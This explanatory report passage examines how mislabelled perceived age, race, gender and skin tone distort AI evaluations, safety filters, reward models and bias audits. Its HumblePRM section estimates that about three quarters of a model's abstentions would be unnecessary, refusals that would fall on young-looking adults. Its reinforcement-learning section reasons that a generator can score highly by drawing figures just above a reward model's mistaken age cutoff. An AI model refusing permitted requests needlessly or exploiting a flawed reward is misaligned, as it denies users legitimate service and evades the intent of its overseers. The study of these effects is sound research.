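
Error rates like these would hardly affect the Center's main result, because correcting for them only changes the measured 65% to 67%. But they would make the software alone too unreliable to count sexualised images of children. If it had a false positive rate of 5% for that label, it would flag about 1,000 of the 20,000 images even if none showed a sexualised child. The count of 101 therefore depends on the accuracy of the people who reviewed the flags. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of 1,000 false alarms, they would add ten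 images to the count in the sample and 2,300 to the estimate.

Failing to identify children would bias the estimate downward. In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a spokesperson for the Center said that the estimate came from "a manually reviewed, representative sample". According to The Star, staff reviewed for age only the images that the software had flagged as likely to show a child, so this review would have missed any child the software misclassified as an adult.

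The accounts that describe the Center's method do not include error rates for this combined process, so the next table uses assumed rates.

| Assumption | Images in sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All 101 correct, none missed | 101 | 23,300 |
| 10% of the 101 were adults | 91 | 21,000 |
| 30% of the 101 were adults | 71 | 16,300 |
| Software and reviewers found 80% of the children | 126 | 29,200 |
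| Software and reviewers found 50% of the children | 202 | 46,700 |

If the aim is to count everyone under 18, the count seems more likely to be too low than too high, because the word "clearly" means that doubtful cases are labeled as adults. In the earlier calculation for Facebook's moderators, such a rule missed about 69% of people who had just turned seventeen. The images the Center's reviewers left out would mostly show older teenagers, along with adults who look like them. Some of these images were altered photographs of real people, whose dates of birth could in principle show whether they were under 18. According to The Independent, the Center did not examine the original pictures or the requests.

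The estimate of 23,338 also excludes drawings. Red Hot Cyber reports that Grok made about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, which the Center counted separately. If those were sexualised too, including them would raise the total to about 33,000. British law on prohibited images covers cartoon figures, while the American wording of 2003 leaves drawings out. Choosing the broader definition would then raise the estimate by more than twice the margin of sampling error.

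## How label errors enter training

Developers also train AI systems on labels of "minor" and "adult". A system trained on wrong labels repeats the error on similar pictures until somebody retrains it, whereas an evaluator who miscounts can publish a correction.

Developers use these labels to train safety classifiers, which then sort new pictures. A developer who doesn't want a generator to draw children can use a classifier to remove pictures of children from the generator's training data. In reinforcement learning, the labels help determine which outputs a model is rewarded for.

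### Random, group-dependent and image-dependent errors

Machine-learning researchers call wrong labels in training data "label noise". How much harm it does depends on how many pictures are mislabeled and which ones.

Random noise affects all pictures alike, for example when a tired rater presses the wrong key on one picture in twenty. Correct labels still outnumber wrong ones at every age, so a classifier with enough examples can learn the right cut-off. Group-dependent noise occurs at different rates in different groups of people. Adultification would cause it if raters saw only Black teenagers as older than they are. Image-dependent noise varies with the picture, so many raters mislabel a seventeen-year-old girl while hardly any mislabel a toddler.

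Errors in age labels therefore depend largely on the image. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats image-dependent noise as the more realistic model of annotation mistakes, and *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) suggests that errors on hard examples are harder to fix than random ones. Many correction methods nevertheless assume that labels flip at random or at one fixed rate per category. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) attributes this to how little researchers know about the real causes of annotation errors. The forensic studies provide some of this knowledge for age by showing that errors cluster near the cut-off.

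Group-dependent noise can go unnoticed because the usual checks rely on the same labels. Suppose raters judge one group's ages correctly but overestimate another's by a year. A classifier may then learn a different cut-off for each group. It would look equally accurate for both when scored against the raters' labels, and only dates of birth would show that it misses the second group's seventeen-year-olds. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives a constructed example in which training on noisy labels makes a classifier seem fair when it is not.

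*GFLC* (2025) cites experiments in which forcing equal results across groups on noisy labels reduced accuracy for groups whose labels had been correct. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) combines the labels of biased raters so that each group receives a given label at about the same rate, which requires no true labels. For age, this works only if the groups contain similar shares of minors. If one group's pictures came from schools and the other's from offices, forcing equal rates would create errors.

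### A one-year bias moves the cut-off

Suppose raters overestimate every teenager's age by one year on average, and their guesses have a standard deviation of two years. The table shows how often they would label people of different ages "adult".

| Recorded age | "Adult" labels without bias | "Adult" labels with a one-year bias |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2% | 7% |
| 16 | 16% | 31% |
| 17 | 31% | 50% |
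| 17½ | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 50% | 69% |
| 19 | 69% | 84% |

A classifier trained to agree with as many labels as possible gives each picture its most common label. If raters are unbiased, that label changes from "minor" to "adult" at a recorded age of 18. If they overestimate age by one year, it changes at 17, so the classifier learns a threshold of 17 and labels every seventeen-year-old an adult, even though the raters mislabelled only about 60% of them. This assumes that pictures reveal recorded age clearly. In practice, the threshold would be blurred around 17.

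If raters share a bias, training on more pictures would only lead the model to learn the wrong cutoff between labels more precisely, and adding more raters per picture would not remove the bias. Soft labels would not help either, because a label that records a 60% chance of "adult" would contain the same bias.

The one-year figure is an illustration, and the real bias could go in either direction. *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026) describes how people generally overestimate the ages of younger people, whereas the Dartmouth raters underestimated the ages of most of the teenagers they saw. A one-year underestimate would move the cutoff to 19. Neither shift is an error if the classifier is meant to judge apparent age as these raters perceive it.

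Human guesses of age can be better training labels than recorded ages, even when the goal is to predict recorded age. In *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression* (2019), Jacques Junior, Ozcinar and colleagues trained networks to predict recorded age from the APPA-REAL photographs. Their network had a mean absolute error of 7.48 years when trained on apparent ages and 7.78 years when trained on recorded ages. One proposed reason is that people who look much older or younger than they are add noise when the label is their recorded age. The apparent ages were also stable, since each was the average of about 38 guesses, according to *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020).

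That advantage may disappear in newer software. It was 1.2 years in the simplest network that Jacques Junior and colleagues tried and only 0.3 years in a better one. Both figures are averages over people of all ages, so they don't show which labels would give a more accurate cutoff at 18.

Recorded ages can also be wrong. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) warns that a model trained on declared dates of birth learns to match those records. The model's reported accuracy therefore measures how well it matches the declared dates, including any false ones.

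### Correcting for known error rates

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to train on wrong labels as if they were right, provided that the error rates are known. Their method changes the loss, the penalty that a classifier receives for a bad prediction. Let *m* be the share of minors whom raters label "adult", and *f* the share of adults whom they label "minor". *L*(minor) is the penalty a prediction would receive if the true label were "minor", and *L*(adult) is the penalty if it were "adult". The corrected penalties are:

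- for a picture labelled "minor": [(1 − *f*)·*L*(minor) − *m*·*L*(adult)] / (1 − *m* − *f*)
- for a picture labelled "adult": [(1 − *m*)·*L*(adult) − *f*·*L*(minor)] / (1 − *m* − *f*)

Suppose *m* is 20% and *f* is 10%. Of 100 pictures of real minors, 80 have the first penalty and 20 have the second. The *L*(adult) terms cancel, since 80 × 0.2 equals 20 × 0.8. The average penalty is then exactly *L*(minor), the same as with correct labels. The same happens for adults. The denominator is *s* − *f*, as in the Rogan–Gladen correction, so this method also becomes unstable when labels carry little information.

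Natarajan and colleagues also showed that moving the classifier's threshold has a similar effect. At these error rates, a person with an even chance of being a minor gets the label "minor" 45% of the time, so the classifier should answer "minor" whenever the predicted probability of that label is above 45%, instead of 50%. In one test on artificial data, their methods were more than 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels corrupted. But the researchers had flipped those labels at a constant rate for each category, as the theory assumes.

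Errors in judging age don't follow that pattern. If the training set is spread evenly from ages 8 to 28, the raters with the one-year bias mislabel about 14% of the minors and 4% of the adults. Using those averages in the same correction gives a threshold of 45%, which moves the cutoff from 17 to only about 17¼. Three quarters of the error remains, because 14% is far too high for ten-year-olds and far too low for people aged seventeen and a half. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) also notes that developers seldom know the error rates.

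Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, allowed each picture its own error rate. They proved that if a picture's chance of a wrong label doesn't depend on its true category and is always below one half, a method that learns the best classifier for the noisy labels also learns the best one for the true labels. Unbiased raters can keep that chance below one half even near 18, but the one-year bias raises it above one half for everyone between 17 and 18.

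Menon and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of noise that is heaviest near the boundary, the noisy labels still rank pictures in the correct order. The order is also correct in the one-year example, because the share of "adult" labels rises steadily with age. A developer with some photographs of known age could therefore keep the classifier's scores and change its threshold. Answering "minor" whenever the expected share of "minor" labels is above 31% would return the age cutoff to 18.

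Newer methods relax some of these assumptions but still need the labels to be right on average in some sense. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) covers noise that depends on the image, as long as each label remains informative about that image's true category. Its results also depend on how many cases lie near the boundary between categories. Such cases may be rare in pneumonia diagnosis, but they could make up most of a set of generated images of young adults.

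*Dual-Granularity Learning for Regression with Continuous Noisy Labels* (Guo, Wang and Yi, 2026) presents GRAIN, a method for estimating numbers such as age. Part of the network learns to predict small errors in individual labels. Where an error seems large, the method relies less on the exact label and more on the order of the age groups. The researchers tested GRAIN by adding random errors to the age labels of face photographs. With extra image variations, it had a mean absolute error of 6.8 to 7.4 years, depending on the noise, compared with 8.1 to 10.3 years for ordinary training. The theory behind GRAIN assumes that label errors average zero, so it offers no protection against raters who all guess a year too high.

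### Filtering a generator's training data

Child-safety organisations recommend removing pictures of children from training sets that also contain adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well software can find those pictures and what else the filtering removes.

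They compared more than 20 detectors on two samples of captioned web images. The first was the set of 10,000 images from CC3M that Kireev and colleagues had labelled earlier. The second was a new set of 2,000 images from LAION-Face, a collection of pictures with faces. The table shows the most sensitive detector of each type.

| Sample | Information used | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
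|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Picture | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The combined detectors flag an image if either the picture or the caption suggests a child, so they produce false alarms from both. On CC3M, the combined detector finds about 100 more child images than the picture-only detector, but it also wrongly flags about 2,000 more images without children, or about 20 false alarms for each extra child image. Some false alarms have nothing to do with judging age, because the combined detector searches captions for strings of letters and finds "brat" in "celebration".

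Creţu and colleagues used that combined detector to filter CC3M and LAION-Face. It removed 27.2% of CC3M's roughly 2.27 million images, and by their figures, about three quarters of the removed images did not show a child. It missed an estimated 9,800 child images in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face, which has 34.3 million images.

The researchers then trained generators on the filtered and unfiltered collections, with the same starting point and other training conditions. They asked each generator 50 times for a "woman", a "mother" and a "playground", and raters judged the pictures. For both collections, the generators trained on filtered data produced older-looking women when asked for a "mother". Filtering LAION-Face also led to more paintings and other stylised images of "woman" and "mother", and fewer of the "playground" pictures showed a playground.

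A filter with fewer false positives removed some of these effects. With LAION-Face, the women and mothers were no longer significantly older or more stylised than those from the unfiltered generator. With CC3M, however, this filter led to fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers, changes that were not significant with the first filter. With so many comparisons and only 50 pictures per request, chance may explain some of the differences.

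These experiments show that filtering can change how a generator draws adults, but not that errors in judging age caused the change. A filter that mistakes young women for children would make the remaining women older on average. A filter that made no errors could have the same effect, because it would remove photos of mothers with their children, and those mothers are probably younger than mothers pictured alone. The improvement on LAION-Face suggests that false positives were part of the cause, but it doesn't show how many of them came from misjudging age.

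If a filtered generator draws older-looking women, its measured vulnerability rate could also fall even if it draws just as many minors, because labellers would mistake fewer adults for minors. Creţu and colleagues did not test this inference.

### Scoring outputs in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often uses a reward model, which learns from labelled examples to score another model's outputs. If labellers systematically misjudge age, the reward model can learn their bias and pass it on through its scores.

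Suppose a generator produces 100 pictures of wholly synthetic people. The viewers whose impressions define the standard see 80 figures as 18 or over, 10 as 17 and 10 as younger. The labellers see everyone as a year older than those viewers do, so the reward model trained on their labels penalises only the 10 youngest-looking figures. If training eliminates figures like those and leaves the rest in the same proportions, about 11 of the next 100 will look 17 to the viewers. The true rate of figures who look under 18 falls from 20% to about 11%, while the rate measured by the reward model falls from 10% to zero.

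Reinforcement learning can also make such an error more common, because it changes which pictures the generator produces. If another part of the score favours youthful faces, the generator scores highest by drawing figures just above the reward model's mistaken age cutoff. If the labellers overestimate only one group's ages, the remaining violations will be concentrated in that group. These effects are inferences from how the training works rather than observed results for apparent age. An evaluator could test for them by having a separate panel judge the generator's pictures before and after training.

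### When a model's judgements become labels

Developers often use one model to label training data for the next because hiring people costs more. Nowak (2026) tried this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* while building a research prototype that estimates ages in video. The model that supplied the labels had a mean absolute error of 3.65 years. Nowak reports that its labels kept the new model's error near that level and outweighed the information in the cleaner labels. Training a model on its own judgements did not improve it.

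This is direct evidence that a model's age errors can limit its successor, but it isn't a clean experiment, because the first training plan combined both techniques with a learning rate that was far too high. Training changed the model too much at each step, and the model got steadily worse. In Nowak's separate comparison of age estimators, two widely used open-source packages gave children aged 5 to 12 average estimated ages between 27 and 35. A developer who used either package to label training pictures would teach the next model that many children are adults.

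The effect of a tie-break rule can also compound if each generation of models applies it to the previous generation's labels. OpenAI's rule for its upload classifier was to label doubtful cases "child". Suppose a model's uncertainty about each person's age has a standard deviation of two years, and it labels anyone with more than a 20% chance of being under 18 a child. It would then label people as children if it estimated their age at less than about 19.7. If a second model learns that cutoff, is equally uncertain and applies the same rule, the cutoff rises to about 21.4, and a third model would raise it to about 23. This drift is hypothetical. Soft labels would prevent it by letting the developer apply the rule once, at the end.

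### Training a model to abstain

A model that can answer "I can't tell" does not have to put every boundary case into a category. In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained vision-language models to give this kind of answer when an image is ambiguous. They call an image ambiguous if it has at least two plausible readings, one of them unsafe, and no visible detail shows which is right. For example, a pile of unmarked capsules could be vitamins or illegal drugs. Their ten kinds of ambiguity do not include apparent age, although the woman at the party would fit the definition.

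The reward model learned from 3,000 examples, half of them with ambiguous images. Each example has an image, a question and a written answer in three steps: a description of the image, a judgement of whether the evidence supports a conclusion, and a response. Half of the answers are sound in all three steps. A quarter have a wrong description, and another quarter have a correct description but an overconfident judgement. Other AI models made the ambiguous images and wrote the answers, including the deliberate errors, so the training set itself depends on machine judgements.

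HumblePRM scores each step separately, so it can penalise a confident guess that follows an accurate description. Reddy and colleagues compared it with a reward model that was trained on the same examples but scored only the final response. They used each reward model to train Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E4B by reinforcement learning. The last two columns of the table use different grading instructions from the first two.

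| Model and reward | Clear images: correct | Ambiguous images: declined for that reason | Ambiguous images: abstained | Clear, safe images: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no reward training | 47.4% | 48.7% | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, final response scored | 54.7% | 48.3% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen, each step scored | 54.1% | 61.6% | 91.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemma, no reward training | 60.1% | 59.0% | 12.1% | 0.2% |
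| Gemma, final response scored | 62.6% | 55.4% | 28.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma, each step scored | 63.2% | 63.6% | 38.8% | 1.8% |

Scoring each step worked best on ambiguous images for both models under both sets of instructions, with little or no loss on clear ones. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Scoring only the final response did not change Qwen's result on ambiguous images under the first instructions, but more than tripled its abstentions under the second. The AI judge that graded all the answers had also helped select the ambiguous images. Reddy and colleagues did not check the ambiguity labels or the grading against human judgements, or repeat the training to see how much the results varied.

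The share of abstentions that are unnecessary depends on how common ambiguous images are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests involve an ambiguous image and the rest are clear and safe. At its rates in the study, the best Qwen model would abstain on about 18 of the ambiguous requests and 47 of the others, so nearly three quarters of its abstentions would be unnecessary. When the attribute is age, many of these unnecessary abstentions would probably involve young-looking adults, though the study did not test this.

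The system also needs a rule for what happens when the model abstains. It can send the picture to a human reviewer, who then has to judge the difficult cases. If it refuses the request instead, "I can't tell" has the same effect as "minor".

### Cautious labels and young-looking adults

Deliberate caution is easiest to defend when a developer filters training data, because a missed image of a child stays in the dataset, while leaving out a photograph of a 22-year-old woman does her no individual harm. The filtering study shows that caution still has a drawback, since it can change how an image generator depicts women in general.

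The argument is weaker when a classifier decides what a person may do. Young-looking adults then suffer nearly all the harm, and they suffer it repeatedly, because if one system classifies a woman as a child, others trained on similar labels are likely to do the same. If raters tend to underestimate the ages of some group, that group will contain more of these misclassified adults.

Nowak's prototype sends anyone whose first age estimate is under 20 to a second model that specialises in children. This reduced the average error for people up to 18 by 0.18 years, but it made estimates for adults less accurate and raised the average error across all ages by 0.10 years. The prototype sent 7.6% of people aged 19 to 30 to the children's model.

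A developer can protect children without cautious training labels, which record doubtful cases as "child". The developer can ask raters for their best estimate, train on soft labels and then lower the probability threshold for classifying someone as a minor. If the probabilities are accurate, this protects as many children as cautious labels would. It also lets the developer choose different thresholds for filtering, for refusing requests and for measuring a vulnerability rate, which cautious labels don't allow.

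## Labels that depend on perceived race, gender or skin tone

Evaluators use labels for perceived race, gender and skin tone mainly to find out whether a system treats groups of people differently, or how often an image generator draws each group. When a rater can't tell whether someone is 17 or 19, a developer can choose the error that does less harm. Developers rarely have that choice with perceived race, gender or skin tone. If a rater can't decide whether a generated figure looks Latino or white, neither label protects anyone, and a tie-break rule that favours either one distorts the count.

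| Attribute | What can check the label for a real person | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Date of birth | A number, often with a cut-off |
| Gender | The person's own statement | Categories without an order |
| Race | The person's own statement | Categories without an order, which differ between datasets |
| Skin tone | A colour measurement, or a trained rater's judgement | A position on a scale from light to dark |

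A self-description is a less definite reference than a date of birth. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023) points out that even self-reported race and gender are subjective, and that many people find them complicated to specify. Self-descriptions can still reveal errors. Wei and colleagues used FairFace, a classifier trained on 108,501 photographs that outside annotators had labelled by appearance. When they tested it on the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects described themselves, its results matched the self-descriptions for 97% of subjects on gender and 90% on race.

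A synthetic figure has no self-description, just as it has no date of birth. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) concludes that self-identified race and gender can't be meaningfully extended to generated people, so any label only approximates how they look to others. Much of the account of age therefore applies here too. Raters can share a bias that averaging doesn't remove, and a different panel can give a different answer. However, mean absolute error doesn't apply to race or gender, because there is no numerical distance between categories such as "Latino" and "white". An evaluation has to examine which categories the labeller confuses instead.

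### OpenAI's bias tables

OpenAI included tables of these labels in its March 2025 card for GPT-4o's image generator. It used requests that left people's attributes open, such as "a doctor", and labelled the resulting figures automatically. These are the results for requests about individuals:

| Label | DALL·E 3 (older generator) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Male / female | 86% / 14% | 79% / 21% |
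| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |
| Light / medium / dark / very dark skin | 90% / 10% / 0% / 0% | 59% / 29% / 12% / 0% |

For each figure, the labeller had to choose one of two genders, one of seven races and one of four skin tones. The tables have no "can't tell" category. OpenAI cites FairFace for race and the Monk scale for skin tone, but doesn't name the labeller or give its error rates.

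The gender figure is probably the most reliable. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), FairFace was more than 99% accurate on gender when the request specified a gender. If OpenAI's labeller mistook 1% of men for women and 1% of women for men, correcting for this would raise the figure only from 79% to about 80%.

The percentages for white and Latino people are less certain. Suppose that, to most viewers, 72% of the figures looked white and none looked Latino. A labeller that called 7% of the white-looking figures Latino would report 67% white and 5% Latino, as in the table. A labeller would report the same numbers if 57% looked white and 15% looked Latino, and it called two thirds of the Latino-looking figures white. The published table is therefore consistent with both a generator that draws no Latino people and one that draws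 them 15% of the time.

The rise in Black figures from 0% to 19% is harder to attribute to label errors. If the labeller often mislabelled white figures as Black, it should have done so with DALL·E 3 too, where 90% of the figures were white and it labelled none as Black. This assumes that OpenAI used the same labeller for both generators and that both drew equally recognisable faces.

OpenAI considers two other measures more useful than these shares, and both are more sensitive to label errors. The first is the proportion of requests for which 20 pictures include at least two values of an attribute. For race, it rose from 52% with DALL·E 3 to 85% with GPT-4o. But a single wrong label among the 20 is enough to make a uniform set look varied. If every figure looked white, independent errors would produce these results:

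| Labels that are wrong | Requests that appear to give racially varied figures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |

DALL·E 3's result of 52% limits how much of the improvement such errors could explain. If the labeller made them equally often on every request, its error rate on DALL·E 3's figures was at most about 3.6%, because a higher rate would have pushed the result above 52% even without any real variety. The same error rate for GPT-4o would leave at least 33 of its 85 points unexplained. However, GPT-4o's figures may have been harder to label.

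The second measure, Shannon entropy, is 0 when every figure has the same label and 1 when all labels are equally common. If 20 figures all look white and the labeller calls two of them Latino, entropy for that request rises from 0 to about 0.17, assuming OpenAI scaled it to the seven categories. DALL·E 3's reported average was 0.13.

OpenAI reports each attribute separately, so even perfect labels would not show how often combinations of attributes appear. Wei and colleagues counted combinations and found that young Black women made up an average of 1.3% of the faces from their eight generators, compared with an estimated 5.3% or so of the world population. In one generator's images, 36% of the faces were women and 8.8% were Black people, but only 1.9% were young Black women.

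OpenAI's 67% can't be compared directly with the later result in Balestrio's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), because the generator, the requests and probably the labeller were all different. Balestrio generated 1,600 pictures with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and the DeepFace software labelled 96.9% of the figures white. The wording of the request matters a great deal. When Balestrio asked for "a human being", 99.2% of the figures were labelled men, compared with 27.5% for "someone". OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its card for Images 2.5 contain no demographic tables that would allow a direct comparison.

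### Skin tone on the Monk scale

Skin tone labels can be uncertain even though software can measure the colour of each pixel, because that colour also depends on the light, the camera and anything on the skin. Balestrio corrected for lighting and excluded the eyes and lips, but still found that women measured darker, partly because the generators often drew them with blush on their cheeks.

A skin tone scale assigns labels to colours. The older Fitzpatrick scale has six types based on how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and critics say it distinguishes light tones better than dark ones. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-tone scale to cover a wider range. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) reports that the reference colours in Monk's scale were defined under uncalibrated light, so they don't remove the effect of lighting.

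Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, tested how consistently people use the Monk scale. They photographed 19 people, who together covered all ten tones, in good and poor light. Each person's pictures were taken within four hours so that a tan could not change the label. Monk approved a reference label for each person.

Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States rated the well-lit pictures and, about a week later, the poorly lit ones. The median rating was within one tone of Monk's label for 88.9% of pictures in India and 83.4% in the US. The two groups differed significantly on three pictures. For one person, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the US photographers 5 to 7. This is weak evidence that the groups rate differently, because comparing nearly forty pictures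 would produce one or two significant differences by chance.

A larger experiment gave stronger evidence. Trained raters in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled all 1,515 pictures, with five raters per country for each picture. Within each country, the intraclass correlation was 0.86 to 0.94 across all pictures of a person, but ratings differed systematically between countries. The median of all 25 raters was within one tone of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. Ratings also differed between countries in a set of 86,809 faces from ordinary web pictures, though with so many faces even a small difference would be statistically significant.

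Even correlations this high allow a lot of disagreement about individual labels. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), independent annotators relabelled 1,000 people, 100 for each Monk tone. They chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone 88% of the time. With people spread evenly over ten tones, that pattern corresponds to an intraclass correlation of about 0.94. The correlation is high because most disagreements are small compared with the full range from very light to very dark skin.

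Disagreements of one tone can change the results when an evaluator groups the tones. OpenAI reported four groups but did not explain the boundaries between them. If "light" ended at tone 4, raters who saw everyone as one tone darker would move all the figures at tone 4 into "medium", and the reported 59% could fall sharply even though the pictures were the same.

Perceived race may also influence skin tone ratings. Schumann and colleagues cite research in which a person's inferred race affected how others saw their skin tone. In a survey for *Skin Deep* (2023), more annotators disagreed that race had been a factor in their ratings than disagreed with the other statements. People don't always notice such influences, so their answers don't rule out an effect of race.

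Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings per picture when its quality is unknown, with two raters from each of five regions. They also suggest considering raters from the region where people will use a system, if the evaluator knows it. *TrueSkin* (2025) instead excludes pictures on which fewer than four of six annotators agreed.

### How well people agree about generated figures

Newer studies mostly find close agreement on gender and less on race. The table gives the chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between human raters.

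| Study | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* | 0.79 | Not labelled |
| *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) | 0.89 | Not given here |

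The categories and pictures differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the raters. The lowest figure comes from videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2, in which many people looked biracial or ethnically ambiguous, so the researchers dropped race from their analysis. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering* reports that FairFace identified race correctly in about 95% of faces, but the prompts for those images had named the race. A generator asked for "Black women" probably draws people whose race is easier to recognise than one asked for "a person". The 95% figure may therefore overstate accuracy on images whose prompts don't name a race, which are the kind that bias audits usually count.

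Disagreement is concentrated in a few categories. In the study by Mucher and colleagues, kappa for the Hispanic category was only 0.46, and in 59% of the disagreements about it, the other label was white. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled the full set, was more likely than the human raters to call a white-looking figure Hispanic. In the study by Wei and colleagues, 19 raters correctly identified white, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces. Wei and colleagues therefore merged these three groups, which makes the counts more reliable but hides any difference in how often a generator draws each group.

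Such confusions can change which generator appears to match the population best. Mucher and colleagues compared the racial mix from three generators with US census data. The average distance was 0.310 for Flux Schnell and 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast, on a scale from 0 for an identical mix to 1 for no overlap. Moving one figure in 500 from one category to another can change this distance by 0.002, so label errors could easily reverse the order of these two generators. Label errors are less likely to explain the higher distance of 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, because they would have to affect about one figure in seven.

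Gender labels are more robust, even with little checking. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace to label 8,100 generated pictures. One researcher checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 48, which is compatible with an error rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The study's main finding was a male share of 76.4%. Even if 14% of all the figures were women whom DeepFace mistook for men, the true share would still be about 62%.

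Changing the labeller can make a much bigger difference for other visible attributes. *EquiSteer* (2026) presents a method for making generated people more varied. On the same pictures from the generator SDXL, the method reduced the imbalance in body type by 31% when CLIP labelled them and by 62% when GPT-4o did. The size of this gap depended on the generator, because the two labellers gave nearly the same improvement for a second one, 41% and 42%. With the unmodified SDXL, one labeller found glasses on 88% of doctors, while CLIP found them on 10%. Whether a figure wears glasses leaves little room for interpretation, so at least one labeller must have been wrong about many of the pictures.

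### Dialect and toxicity

Perceived group membership can also affect labels on text, where raters infer who is writing from the language rather than from a face. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), by Maarten Sap and colleagues, found that in widely used collections of tweets, raters had more often given labels such as "offensive" to tweets with features of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Classifiers trained on these labels then labeled tweets in the dialect, and tweets by people who identified themselves as African American, offensive up to twice as often as others.

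Sap and colleagues showed some raters the likely dialect or race of a tweet's author. These raters were less likely than others to call tweets in African American English offensive. The words were the same, so the label depended partly on who the rater thought had written them.

The extra information may have corrected a mistake, because an expression that sounds hostile to an outsider may be friendly among people who use the dialect. It may instead have made raters more lenient towards one group. As with apparent age, the right interpretation depends on what the label is supposed to record. Knowing the dialect helps if the label records how the intended readers would take a tweet, but the answers given without that information are closer to the target if it records how any reader would react. The software that identified the dialect could also be wrong.

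Later studies examined how raters' own identities and beliefs relate to their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that raters who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Schumann and colleagues cite work by Goyal and colleagues, who recruited separate groups of African American and LGBTQ raters and found differences in how they labelled toxicity. Raters can describe themselves, so an evaluator can measure these differences without guessing anyone's identity from appearance, but the evaluator must still decide whose label should count.

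### The dispute over assigning categories

Critics object to the categories as well as the errors. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes argued that research on automatic gender recognition generally treats gender as binary and visible from the body, which excludes transgender people. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) accepts part of this criticism. It calls judging identity from appearance "inherently impossible", limits its labels to perceived categories and lets annotators choose "Can't answer".

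The objection is strongest for real people, who may never learn that they have been labelled. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people detected in web pictures. They acknowledge that this is ethically fraught and release the labels only on request. On race, their two human raters agreed with each other (kappa 0.65) about as much as they agreed with the software (0.64), so many of the race labels would be open to dispute.

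A label can impose a gender category on a synthetic figure, even though the figure can't be misgendered in the same sense as a real person can. OpenAI's gender table has only "male" and "female", so a generator that often drew people who looked non-binary could get the same scores as one that never did.

Auditors reply that without such labels nobody could show that a system treats groups unequally. Girrbach and colleagues needed labels for all the groups to find that pictures of men and of people who looked Black or Middle Eastern were linked to crime-related content more often than expected. Earlier, *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guessed gender. Balestrio recounts that the software was nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for more than 30% of darker-skinned women. The companies named in the study later greatly reduced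 the gap. The researchers relied on skin types assigned by eye. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that a single author labelled all of the images in one collection of about 30,000 photos.

The auditors have the better argument when the harm depends on appearance. A camera or classifier responds to how a woman looks, so a perceived label may predict the system's errors better than her own description of her race. Their argument doesn't justify keeping the label on her record afterwards or treating it as her identity.

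The legality of labeling pictures by perceived race is also disputed in the United States. The Supreme Court has rejected using racial classifications to balance university admissions. Mucher and colleagues argue that classifying pictures to investigate bias is different because it doesn't distribute benefits or burdens among people, and that courts have accepted comparable testing in housing and employment. They warn that requiring a company's generator to meet demographic targets would be much harder to defend.

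### Other ways to measure unequal treatment

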